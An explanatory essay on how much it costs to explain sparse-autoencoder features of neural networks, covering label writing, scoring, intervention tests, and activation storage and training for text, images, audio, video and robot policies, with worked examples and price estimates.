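# How the cost of explaining AI features changes from text to images, audio, video and action

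## What it takes to explain one feature

Neural networks learn from data, and the people who build them mostly do not know how a trained network computes its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the computation itself to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and check whether they are right. The most popular parts at present are features. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that ideally represents one property of the input, such as Arabic script or verbs that mean "return".

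A large language model can yield millions of features, and each needs a label, a short description in words, that someone has to write and check. Other language models now do most of this work. Developers have begun to try out the results. In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with features as a practical tool when it assessed the alignment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The methods matured on text, but AI systems now also take in images, sound and video, and some control robots. Whether a feature costs more to explain outside text depends on the part of the work being considered.

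### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

A network handles its input as tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or short slices of sound. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Each number is the output of one neuron, so if a layer has d neurons, every activation is a point in a space of d dimensions.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so explaining neurons one at a time fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. Image models also have polysemantic neurons, such as a well-known one in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

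The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction in the space of activations, but there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is on, others look slightly on as well. Interference matters less if features are rare, because they seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues made small networks compress five features into two numbers. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were common, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when features were rare.

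A slightly larger case can serve as a running example. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied six features in two dimensions, with only one feature on at a time. They calculated the error for several arrangements. Five directions spaced evenly round a circle, with the sixth feature left out, give a loss of 0.069. Six directions pointing to the corners of a hexagon give 0.048, so the network does better to crowd in all six. With each direction set to length one, the hexagon is:

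- direction 1 = (1, 0), direction 2 = (0.5, 0.87), direction 3 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- direction 4 = (−1, 0), direction 5 = (−0.5, −0.87), direction 6 = (0.5, −0.87)

The first coordinate acts like a polysemantic neuron, since all six features change it. A worse problem is that directions 1 and 3 add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly direction 2. An activation of (0.5, 0.87) could therefore mean either that feature 2 is on alone or that features 1 and 3 are on together. We can resolve the ambiguity only by assuming that few features are on at once (here, one).

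That assumption is sparsity, and the whole method depends on it. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) proved that when directions are spread as evenly as geometry allows, a simple network can always identify which features are active, provided that the number of active features stays below the order of √d. Large trained networks may not store information this way. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true or only a useful way to think, and they point out that the field still has no satisfactory definition of a feature.

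### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns the feature directions from recorded activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature values that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-4, an activation x passes through these formulas:

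z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

E is a table of weights with n rows, one for each feature, and b is an offset. Multiplying by E gives every feature a value. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so at most k of the n entries in z are non-zero. The columns of D are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the rebuilt activation x̂ as close as possible to the original. It doesn't specify which properties the features should represent, so any meaning they have is a by-product of rebuilding the activation from at most k features.

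In the hexagon example, with b at zero, k at one, and the same six directions in E and D, the encoder turns the activation (0.9, 0.1) into the values 0.90, 0.54, −0.36, −0.90, −0.54 and 0.36. TopK keeps the first and discards the others. The decoder returns 0.90 times direction 1, which is (0.9, 0), so the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Two numbers that each mixed several features are now described by one feature, feature 1 at strength 0.90, with a small remainder.

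Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and instead set negative values to zero and added a penalty on the sum of z to the loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a heavy penalty loses information, while a light one leaves too many features on for anyone to interpret. The penalty also shrinks the values of the features that remain, which is one reason Gao and colleagues preferred to fix k.

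Bricken and colleagues tested whether features make more sense to a human reader than neurons do. They extracted 4,096 features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and one of the team scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning that the annotator could not form a guess about it. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large, but the scores are subjective and the model was very small.

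The information that a dictionary of features misses deserves as much attention as the features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran the model with the dictionary's reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. Its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Even labeling all 16 million features would therefore leave a good deal unexplained, because the labels would describe only what the dictionary captures.

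### From a trained model to a tested label

Explaining one feature takes six steps. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) automated the later steps for text, and most of the figures below come from their paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

1. Record activations. Researchers run the model over a large body of input and collect the activations of a chosen layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them for their one-layer model.
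2. Train the dictionary on those activations. Some features end up never switching on. Only the alive features, those that are active on at least some of the data, need labels.
3. Find examples. The model and the SAE run over a probing dataset, the inputs that researchers search for cases in which each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of text.
4. Write the label. An explainer, usually a large language model, reads the examples and describes what they share. Paulo and colleagues showed theirs 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature, with the active tokens marked. From passages about being forced to retreat and wanting to circle back, it produced a label about words for directional movement, often a return.
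5. Score the label. A scorer, again usually a language model, receives the label and a fresh set of passages and predicts where the feature is active. Passages on which the feature is off have to be among them, or a label that is far too broad will pass.
6. Test the feature by intervention. Researchers set the feature to a chosen value while the model runs, which they call steering, and look at what changes in the output.

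A label is a hypothesis until the last two steps are done. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected active examples. It rates the label higher if it predicts activity on unseen examples, both active and inactive, and higher still if it holds up on near misses chosen to make it fail.

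The intervention needs some care. If researchers replace the activation with its edited reconstruction, they also throw away the remainder, and any change in the output may come from that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

In the hexagon, switching off feature 1 this way turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0, 0.1). The cruder method would give (0, 0), needlessly losing the second coordinate. Bricken and colleagues made both kinds of edit to a feature for Arabic script. When they set the feature to zero, their model predicted Arabic text less well. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value and gave the model a plain list of numbers to continue, and the model wrote text that fitted the label.

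The two tests measure different things, so one can't replace the other, though skipping one would save work. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. Across the features they tested, those with low scores on the prediction test had a slight tendency to be easier to explain by their effects.

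### The cost formula

The first three steps serve every feature at once, because a single pass over the probing dataset turns up examples for the whole dictionary. The last three have to be repeated for each feature. That gives a total cost of

C = F + N × (ℓ + s + t)

where F is the fixed cost of recording, training and searching for examples, N is the number of features to explain, and ℓ, s and t are the costs of one label, one score and one intervention test. The average cost of a feature is F/N + ℓ + s + t. Someone who wants to understand ten features of a new model pays nearly everything in F, while someone who wants a million labels has to worry about the bracket.

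F consists of computation and storage, and it can be enormous. When Google DeepMind (2025) built Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. Once somebody has trained and published such dictionaries, others can use them without repeating the work. But there may not always be somebody to do it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

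Calls to an explainer make up ℓ, and calls to a scorer make up most of s. The cost of a call depends mainly on how much the model has to read. For the explainer, forty passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens, plus instructions. Scoring the same label on 100 examples takes 17,000 to 20,000 tokens with the two methods that Paulo and colleagues recommend, although about 70 per cent of those tokens can be cached and reused. Checking a label can therefore cost more than writing it, even for text. The test, t, requires new runs of the model under study, and then a reader for the output.

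Any term in the bracket can include human time. Bricken and colleagues relied on it for their blind comparison, called the approach labour-intensive, and stopped at 162 features and neurons. For text, human time is now largely optional in ℓ, since Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, scored about as well as human-written labels.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. This raises both F and N. But N is partly a choice, because nobody has to label every feature. In a June 2026 note on SAEs that average activations over a whole turn of conversation, Anthropic remarked that many features concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety.

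### Four meanings of richness

A video may take more work to explain than a sentence because it is richer. "Richer" can mean at least four things here, and they do not always occur together.

One factor is the number of tokens per example, or how much material the explainer has to take in to see the feature active once. An SAE also works on one token position at a time, so more tokens mean more activations to record and sort through. According to Anthropic, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature values.

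An input's duration is separate from its length in tokens. A photograph may fill hundreds of tokens and have no duration, whereas a rising pitch or a hand reaching for a cup exists only across several moments. Text has a version of this problem, because some features depend on long contexts. Paulo and colleagues expected their short passages to miss these features, and catching them would have meant showing fewer examples or paying for a stronger explainer.

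How hard a feature is to explain also depends on how well words can describe the content. A text feature responds to material that is already in words, but a texture or the timbre of an instrument may be distinct and still have no common name. The explainer can then interpret every example correctly and still write a poor label.

The fourth meaning is whether a person or a language model can read the model's output directly. Steering a language model produces text, but researchers who steer a network that outputs a list of numbers for another program need a further step before they can say what the feature did.

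| Term | What it consists of | Richness that might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| F, fixed cost | Computation and storage | Tokens per example |
| ℓ, one label | Calls to an explainer, sometimes human time | Tokens per example, extent over time, content that words describe badly |
| s, one score | Calls to a scorer, sometimes human time | The same as for ℓ |
| t, one intervention test | New runs of the model, and a reader for the output | Extent over time, output that nobody can read directly |

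The claim that cost grows with richness could therefore be true of some terms and false of others. It seems least plausible for training. A recorded activation is a list of d numbers, and the encoder, decoder and loss don't depend on whether those numbers came from words or pictures. If training on video costs more, the reason should be the number of activations or the size of the model. Labels and scores should cost more as examples grow longer, unless researchers can show fewer examples, or smaller pieces of them, without making the labels worse. The steepest rise should be in t when the output is no longer text, especially for a robot policy, which has to act before anyone can see what the altered feature did.

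## The price of a label, from text to video

Labels and scores come mostly from calls to language models, and the companies that sell access to these models charge one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher rate for the tokens it writes. The cost of one label is therefore

ℓ = p × (h + m × τ) + q × w

where p is the price of a token read, q is the price of a token written, h is the length of the instructions, m is the number of examples, τ is the number of tokens in each example, and w is the length of the answer. A score has the same form but needs more examples. Moving from text to images, sound or video mainly changes τ. Several groups have published figures for text since 2024. For other kinds of input, the price has to come from a calculation.

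### From marked passages to a label

The method goes back to 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read each passage as a list, with one token per line and the strength of the neuron's activation beside it. The OpenAI team released labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that GPT-4's labels were still worse than those written by people.

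In July 2024 EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, described an early version that keeps each passage whole and marks the active tokens. In one example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so the feature evidently responds to idioms. This simpler format seems to produce better labels. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats on neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the labels from marked passages scored higher.

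EleutherAI added activation strengths, the output tokens that the feature promotes, and worked examples of step-by-step reasoning to its explainer's prompt. Scores hardly rose, and the labels tended to become vague because the explainer picked up irrelevant details. Choi and colleagues got lower scores when they asked for reasoning steps. Both groups used models from 2024, so these results may not hold for newer ones. Using only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to produce labels that are too narrow.

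### Scoring a label by prediction

Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation. The scorer uses the label to guess an activation strength for every token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the guessed and real strengths, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

EleutherAI illustrates the possible errors with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Bills and colleagues had met a neuron of this kind, and they credit Leo Gao, a member of the team, with finding it and with first noticing that the labels were too broad. Suppose that the test text consists of three phrases, "don't stop", "the bus will stop" and "won't stop", and that each word is one token. The feature is equally strong on the first and last "stop" and off everywhere else. A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow:

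| Label | Active tokens it catches (recall) | Its predictions that are right (precision) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0.65 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

The two faulty labels each get one token wrong, but the broad one scores higher. EleutherAI criticises simulation for this bias towards recall. The problem is usually worse than in the table, because researchers have tended to run simulations on passages where the feature is strongly active, plus a few random ones. A phrase like "the bus will stop" might never appear in those passages, and the broad label would then look perfect.

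Detection and fuzzing replace the guessed strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks those on which the feature should be active. EleutherAI used 50 passages on which the feature was active, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages on which it was off. In fuzzing, the feature is active in every passage and some tokens are marked. The marks are on the right tokens in 50 passages and on the wrong ones in 20, and the scorer has to say which passages are marked correctly.

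The two tests catch different mistakes. A label that describes the right kind of passage but not the right word can pass detection, while one that names the right word but ignores its context can do well on fuzzing, especially if the word is common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. They also asked people to rate 81 labels against 700 passages and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the simpler tests match human judgment about as well as simulation does.

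Neither test is very good at exposing a label that is too broad. EleutherAI admits that random passages are a weak check on precision, and its scorer was poor at spotting wrong marks. Another check is to have a language model write ten new passages that fit the label and run them through the network. For a significant share of labels, the new passages failed to activate the feature. Either the labels left out some necessary context or the model failed to write suitable passages.

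### What a million text labels cost

EleutherAI published prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest language models:

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per million features, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 963 | 30 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five examples | 778 | 12 | $2,540 |
| Simulation, five examples | 24,075 | 1,598 | $96,000 |

These totals fit a price of about $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, reading 963 tokens for each of a million labels costs about $2,890, and writing 30 million tokens costs another $450. The sum, $3,340, is close to the published figure.

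The price of simulation seems to contain an error. EleutherAI measured 1,598 new prompt tokens and only 74 output tokens, but the price table lists the 1,598 as output tokens, which cost five times as much. With the error corrected, a million simulations would cost about $78,000, still about thirty times the price of detection.

The scoring prices cover only five examples, while EleutherAI's test sets for detection and fuzzing had 70 each. The scorer saw five examples at a time, so a complete test takes 14 calls per feature. At $2,540 per million calls, one test costs about $35,600 per million features and both cost about $71,000, roughly twenty times as much as writing the labels. EleutherAI's headline estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features is about what the labels would cost with a single five-example score each. With both complete tests, the total would be about $112,000 at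 the same rates, though discounts for cached text would lower it a good deal.

Paulo and colleagues later priced a test on 100 examples, and their figures support the larger estimate. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring a million features would cost $55,000 by detection and $62,000 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $315,000 if the scorer could judge all the tokens of a passage in one pass. That requires the model's probabilities for every token in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not supply. Having the scorer write out its guesses token by token instead would cost $2.19 million.

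Scoring with a weaker model saves a lot of money. Detection with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $5,900 per million features, and Paulo and colleagues found that its scores had a similar distribution to Claude's. They also tried a method that would cost about $500 per million features, in which a small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how alike they are. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

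Actual bills also show that testing labels costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 features with GPT-4.1, or about nine cents per feature. Labeling accounted for $5 and scoring for $45. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a lower cost of 2.35 cents per feature, using GPT-5.2 to write the labels and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to test them. Writing a label required about 4,000 input tokens, and testing it required 22,650.

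At cents per label, costs add up quickly because many features are active at once. The same paper reports an average of 4,188 active feature occurrences in a single prompt to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. Labelling them all would cost about $98 if no feature appeared twice. But features recur within and across prompts, so the cost per prompt falls as labels accumulate.

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, labelled all 458,752 neurons in a type of layer that makes up much of Llama 3.1 8B. They spent $15,951 on writing the labels and $5,174 on simulating activations to score them, or 4.6 cents per neuron. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidate labels for its strongest positive activations and 25 for its strongest negative ones, then kept the best label from each set. Each candidate therefore cost less than a tenth of a cent, including scoring. Simulation was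 affordable because they had trained a small model to predict activations directly.

For comparison, a human expert in their study labelled 100 neurons in six hours, or 3.6 minutes each. At that speed, the whole set would take more than 27,000 hours. The expert's labels had an average simulation score of 0.55, against 0.61 for the automated ones, even though the expert could check the score and revise the labels.

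### How often the cheap label is wrong

Early automated labels were poor. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in a version of GPT-2. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the labels named. Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability* adds that the scores of Bills and colleagues fell sharply as the model under study grew.

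Explainers have improved since then, and dictionaries have largely replaced neurons, but the labels still contain many errors. In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand the first 50 labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this pipeline, produced for one dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5. A label passed if it covered most of the feature's activity, stayed short, held up on edge cases, had clear limits and mentioned any obvious effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50, or 38 per cent, failed:

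| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that misses a pattern at paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature that prepares the model to write a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

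With only 50 features sampled, the true rate could be anywhere between about a quarter and a half, and another layer or a stronger explainer might give a different result. Parkhamchuk and Payne also judged the labels by criteria they had set themselves. The three unclear labels are arguably a matter of style, but even without them, 16 of the 50 labels misdescribe the feature.

The standard scores are bad at finding faulty labels. Detection, for example, tests only where a feature is active. For the feature about applications, Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5 per cent on detection, while a human label that identified the effect on the output scored 55 per cent. If a buyer could easily find the faulty labels and discard them, each remaining label would cost only about 1.6 times the list price.

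Careful labels can score badly even when they describe the input. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. A human expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. Across 27 features, human experts averaged 58 per cent on detection and Delphi averaged 85 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe their experts wrote the better labels. They found that more than 98 per cent of a feature's activity is weaker and much noisier than the clean examples at the top. A label meant to cover that activity needs qualifications, which the scorer handles poorly.

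The scores could also be right in some cases, since a complicated label may be a worse guide to the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no clean one-sentence description. If so, paying for a better explainer won't help much. They built an agent that could run its own experiments on a feature, at $0.39 to $1.70 each, and it scored slightly below Delphi.

### The same label for images, sound and video

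Nobody seems to have run one labelling pipeline on text, images, audio and video and published the cost of each, but a rough comparison is possible with a provider that publishes token counts and prices for all four. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers, gives the counts for recent Gemini models. An image takes 1,120 tokens by default, video takes 70 per frame, and audio takes 25 per second. The models sample one frame of video per second by default, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, so a second of silent video takes 70 tokens.

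Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 per million tokens read, whether text, images, video or audio, and $15 per million written. The same prices fit EleutherAI's figures from 2024. At these rates, reading an image costs about a third of a cent, a second of video about a fiftieth of a cent, and a second of audio less than a hundredth of a cent.

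The table below gives the price of a label based on five examples, with 400 tokens of instructions and a 30-token answer, similar to EleutherAI's pipeline. The last column gives the price of detection on 100 examples. For text, it uses the token counts of Paulo and colleagues. For other media, it keeps their repeated instructions but replaces the text passages with examples in that medium. Google bills video with sound for both video and audio tokens, according to an older price list, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*.

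| Example | Tokens per example | One million labels | Detection tests for a million labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passage | 32 | $2,100 | $55,000 |
| Audio, 10 seconds | 250 | $5,400 | $114,000 |
| Image, low resolution | 280 | $5,900 | $123,000 |
| Silent video, 10 seconds | 700 | $12,200 | $249,000 |
| Video with sound, 10 seconds | 950 | $15,900 | $324,000 |
| Image, default resolution | 1,120 | $18,500 | $375,000 |

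The other inputs cost more than text, although five one-second sounds would cost slightly less than five short passages of text. Richer inputs don't always cost more. A single image at the default setting costs as much as 16 seconds of silent video or 45 seconds of audio. The price depends on how many tokens Google allots to each kind of input, and Google allots few to video so that long recordings fit into a prompt.

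Video is cheap to label because the model receives less detail. Each frame gets a sixteenth of the tokens of a default image, and the model receives only one frame per second. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* notes that this rate misses changes that take a fraction of a second. A feature that responds to a hand closing round a cup could be active between two frames, and the explainer would miss the movement. At ten frames per second and the same resolution, a million labels from silent ten-second clips would cost about $107,000, almost six times as much as labels from default images. Google offers a newer mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load, and this could reduce the cost of finding a brief event in a long recording.

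Google fixes audio at 25 tokens per second whatever resolution the developer chooses, so a researcher who suspects that the explainer is missing fine differences in sound can't pay for more detail. Audio tokens also cost more on some models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they are twice the price of text, image or video tokens.

The price gap between image and text labels widens with the number of examples, because the fixed cost of the instructions and answer becomes a smaller share of the total. With five examples, an image label costs almost nine times as much as a text label. With the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues used, a million text labels would cost about $5,500 and a million image labels about $136,000, or 25 times as much. Researchers who need only a few well-chosen images therefore save far more than those who shorten a text prompt.

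Other choices can affect the cost as much as the kind of input does. Google charges the same rate for a model's reasoning as for its writing. If the explainer writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each label, a million labels cost $15,000 more for any kind of input, and the ratio of image cost to text cost falls to two from almost nine. Using a cheaper model changes the total more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, so it could write a million labels from five default images each for about $1,900, less than Gemini 4 Neon would cost for text. These prices don't show whether the labels would be as good.

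The calculation also assumes that one call is enough to turn five images into a label. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), the closest work to a comparison across kinds of input, suggests that it often isn't. A model asked to summarise the images directly, with the active regions marked, often missed what they had in common. The researchers got much better results in every layer they tested when a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, described each image first and a language model then summarised the descriptions.

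The pipeline used open models and the paper's discussion of it gives no prices, but the extra cost is easy to estimate at Google's rates. Five images need six calls instead of one. Each image still goes through the model only once, so most of the increase comes from repeating the instructions. If each description is 30 tokens long, a million labels cost about $27,000 instead of $18,500.

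## Recording activations and training the dictionary

The fixed cost F covers the work that must be done before anyone can write a label. A layer produces one vector for each token, so F depends first on how many tokens an example contains.

### How many vectors one example yields

A sentence gives a language model a few dozen tokens, each with one vector at every layer. An image usually gives more, but the number depends on the model as well as the picture. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on two open vision-language models in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*. LLaVA-NeXT divides its base image into 576 patches and can add more from enlarged crops. InstructBLIP reduces an image to 32 tokens, about as many as a sentence has.

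A video clip can produce thousands of vectors. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) compared two networks. DINOv2, which learned from still images, divides each of 16 frames into 256 patches, giving 4,096 vectors per clip. VideoMAE, which learned from video, produces 8 time steps of 196 patches each, or 1,568 vectors.

Each time a robot policy plans, it processes three kinds of token: image patches, pieces of the instruction and positions in the planned movement. The vision-language-action model (VLA) pi-0.5 handles them in two streams. A vision-language backbone, PaliGemma, reads the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, plans the next 50 actions by refining them over ten passes. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues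 (2026) ran this model on a real arm with two cameras. An attempt lasted up to ten seconds, and the policy planned six times in that period. At 256 patches per camera image, each plan produces 512 image vectors, a handful for the instruction and 50 × 10 = 500 for the actions. Counting one layer of each stream, an attempt yields about 6,000 vectors, roughly one and a half times as many as a DINOv2 clip.

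### Why the feature values need sparse storage

Researchers who search for examples store the feature values, because they would rather not run the model again for every feature. Zhang and colleagues searched 46,684 images. At 576 patches each, that makes about 26.9 million vectors. Each vector holds 4,096 numbers, and the SAE turns it into 131,072 feature values, of which at most 256 are non-zero. At four bytes per number, the storage comes to:

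| Contents | Numbers per patch | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 4,096 | 441 GB |
| Every feature value | 131,072 | 14.1 TB |
| Only the 256 active features, each with its value and its place in the dictionary | 512 | 55 GB |

In the 14-terabyte version, 99.8 per cent of the numbers are zeros. Zhang and colleagues cached their codes as the short list because it omits only those zeros. The difference matters more for video, where the same number of DINOv2-length clips, with the same widths, would fill 100 terabytes in full but only about 390 gigabytes as a list.

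The list contains only what one dictionary has captured, so anyone training a second dictionary has to keep the raw activations or regenerate them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations for *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's first large collection of text dictionaries. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Regenerating makes more sense when the disks are too small or too slow, or when the team knows its training settings in advance.

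Disk space doesn't closely follow the richness of the medium either. The 10,000 clips that Dokme and Vishwanath used produce 41 million DINOv2 vectors, more than the number of patches in the image example. But each vector has only 768 numbers, so the raw activations need about 126 gigabytes, less than a third as much as in the image example.

### What training costs

Training a standard video dictionary on those 10,000 clips takes about 30 minutes on A100 GPUs. Jin and colleagues report that each of their robot dictionaries took a few GPU-hours to train. Text dictionaries can take much longer. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens, in batches of 4,096. Each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which works out to about 24 hours per dictionary.

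Lieberum and colleagues report that the whole Gemma Scope collection used over 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) put it at about 15 per cent of the training computation of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree, since on the usual estimates for those models both come to somewhat over 6 × 10²² operations. The collection contains more than 2,000 dictionaries, so each took on average about 0.01 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

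To see whether richness or model size drives these costs, it helps to separate the parts. Every training vector passes through the weights of the encoder and the decoder, and each has one weight for every pair of a feature and a number in the activation. The arithmetic is therefore roughly proportional to

V × n × d

where V is the number of vectors the SAE sees in training, counting repeats, n is the number of features and d is the width of the activations. The comparison below includes OpenVLA, an older robot policy that writes each movement as seven tokens. It also includes LLaVA-NeXT 7B, for which Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained dictionaries on images and text together.

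| Dictionary | V | n | d | Arithmetic (video = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot actions, pi-0.5 (Jin and colleagues) | 400 million | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.2 |
| Video, DINOv2 (Dokme and Vishwanath) | 410 million | 6,144 | 768 | 1 |
| Robot actions, OpenVLA (Jin and colleagues) | 600 million | 32,768 | 4,096 | 42 |
| Images and text, LLaVA-NeXT 7B (Rajaram and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 32,768 | 4,096 | 104 |
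| Text, Gemma 2 2B (Lieberum and colleagues) | 8 billion | 131,072 | 2,304 | 1,250 |

Of the dictionaries in the table, the plain-text one takes the most arithmetic to train, and one of the robot dictionaries is among those that take the least. The text dictionary needs 1,250 times as much arithmetic as the video dictionary because it has 21 times as many features, activations three times as wide and 20 times as many training vectors. The two robot dictionaries come from the same simulated tasks, yet the arithmetic they need differs by a factor of almost 200. The amount of arithmetic therefore seems to depend on the size of the model and the ambition of the researchers, and hardly at all on the richness of the input. Larger models have wider activations and more layers, and Gao and colleagues found that they also need larger dictionaries. Tools that cover several layers at once add to the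 arithmetic. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), their input batches grow in proportion to the number of layers.

V is partly up to the researcher. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes text dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on only 50 million tokens, at least 80 times fewer than were used for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Researchers have even more choice when inputs contain many tokens, because neighbouring patches often look alike and they don't have to train on all of them. Rajaram and colleagues sampled image and text tokens at random from their data, and otherwise used a method developed for text with no major changes.

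The comparison makes video look better than it should in one respect, because Dokme and Vishwanath's dictionaries explain much less of the original activations than the others do. Even the versions that prioritise reconstruction account for only 31 to 42 per cent of the variance. A more faithful video dictionary might need more features, or more of them active at once, and nobody seems to have measured what that would cost. A larger dictionary doesn't always help, though. Zhang and colleagues doubled theirs to 262,144 features and the loss didn't fall.

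Richness does raise F in other ways. The model has to process a whole clip even if the SAE trains on only a few of its patches, so recording takes more compute as examples get longer. Training can also take longer. A standard SAE treats every patch separately, so its features can flicker on and off between frames. Dokme and Vishwanath added an objective that rewards similar feature values in neighbouring frames, which doubled the training time to about an hour.

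Text for a language model already exists, but to record a robot policy's activations during a task, somebody has to make the policy perform it. Jin and colleagues ran 50 attempts at each of 40 simulated tasks to collect activations, or 2,000 attempts for each policy. In simulation this takes computing time, but on a real arm somebody also has to set up the scene and watch the robot.

### Averaging over tokens

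Averaging vectors is a simple way to reduce their number. Anthropic did this for text with its SAEs for whole turns of conversation. On pi-0.5, averaging the 50 action tokens of a plan would reduce the data to a fiftieth, but it would lose the order of the movement, because the tokens stand for successive actions.

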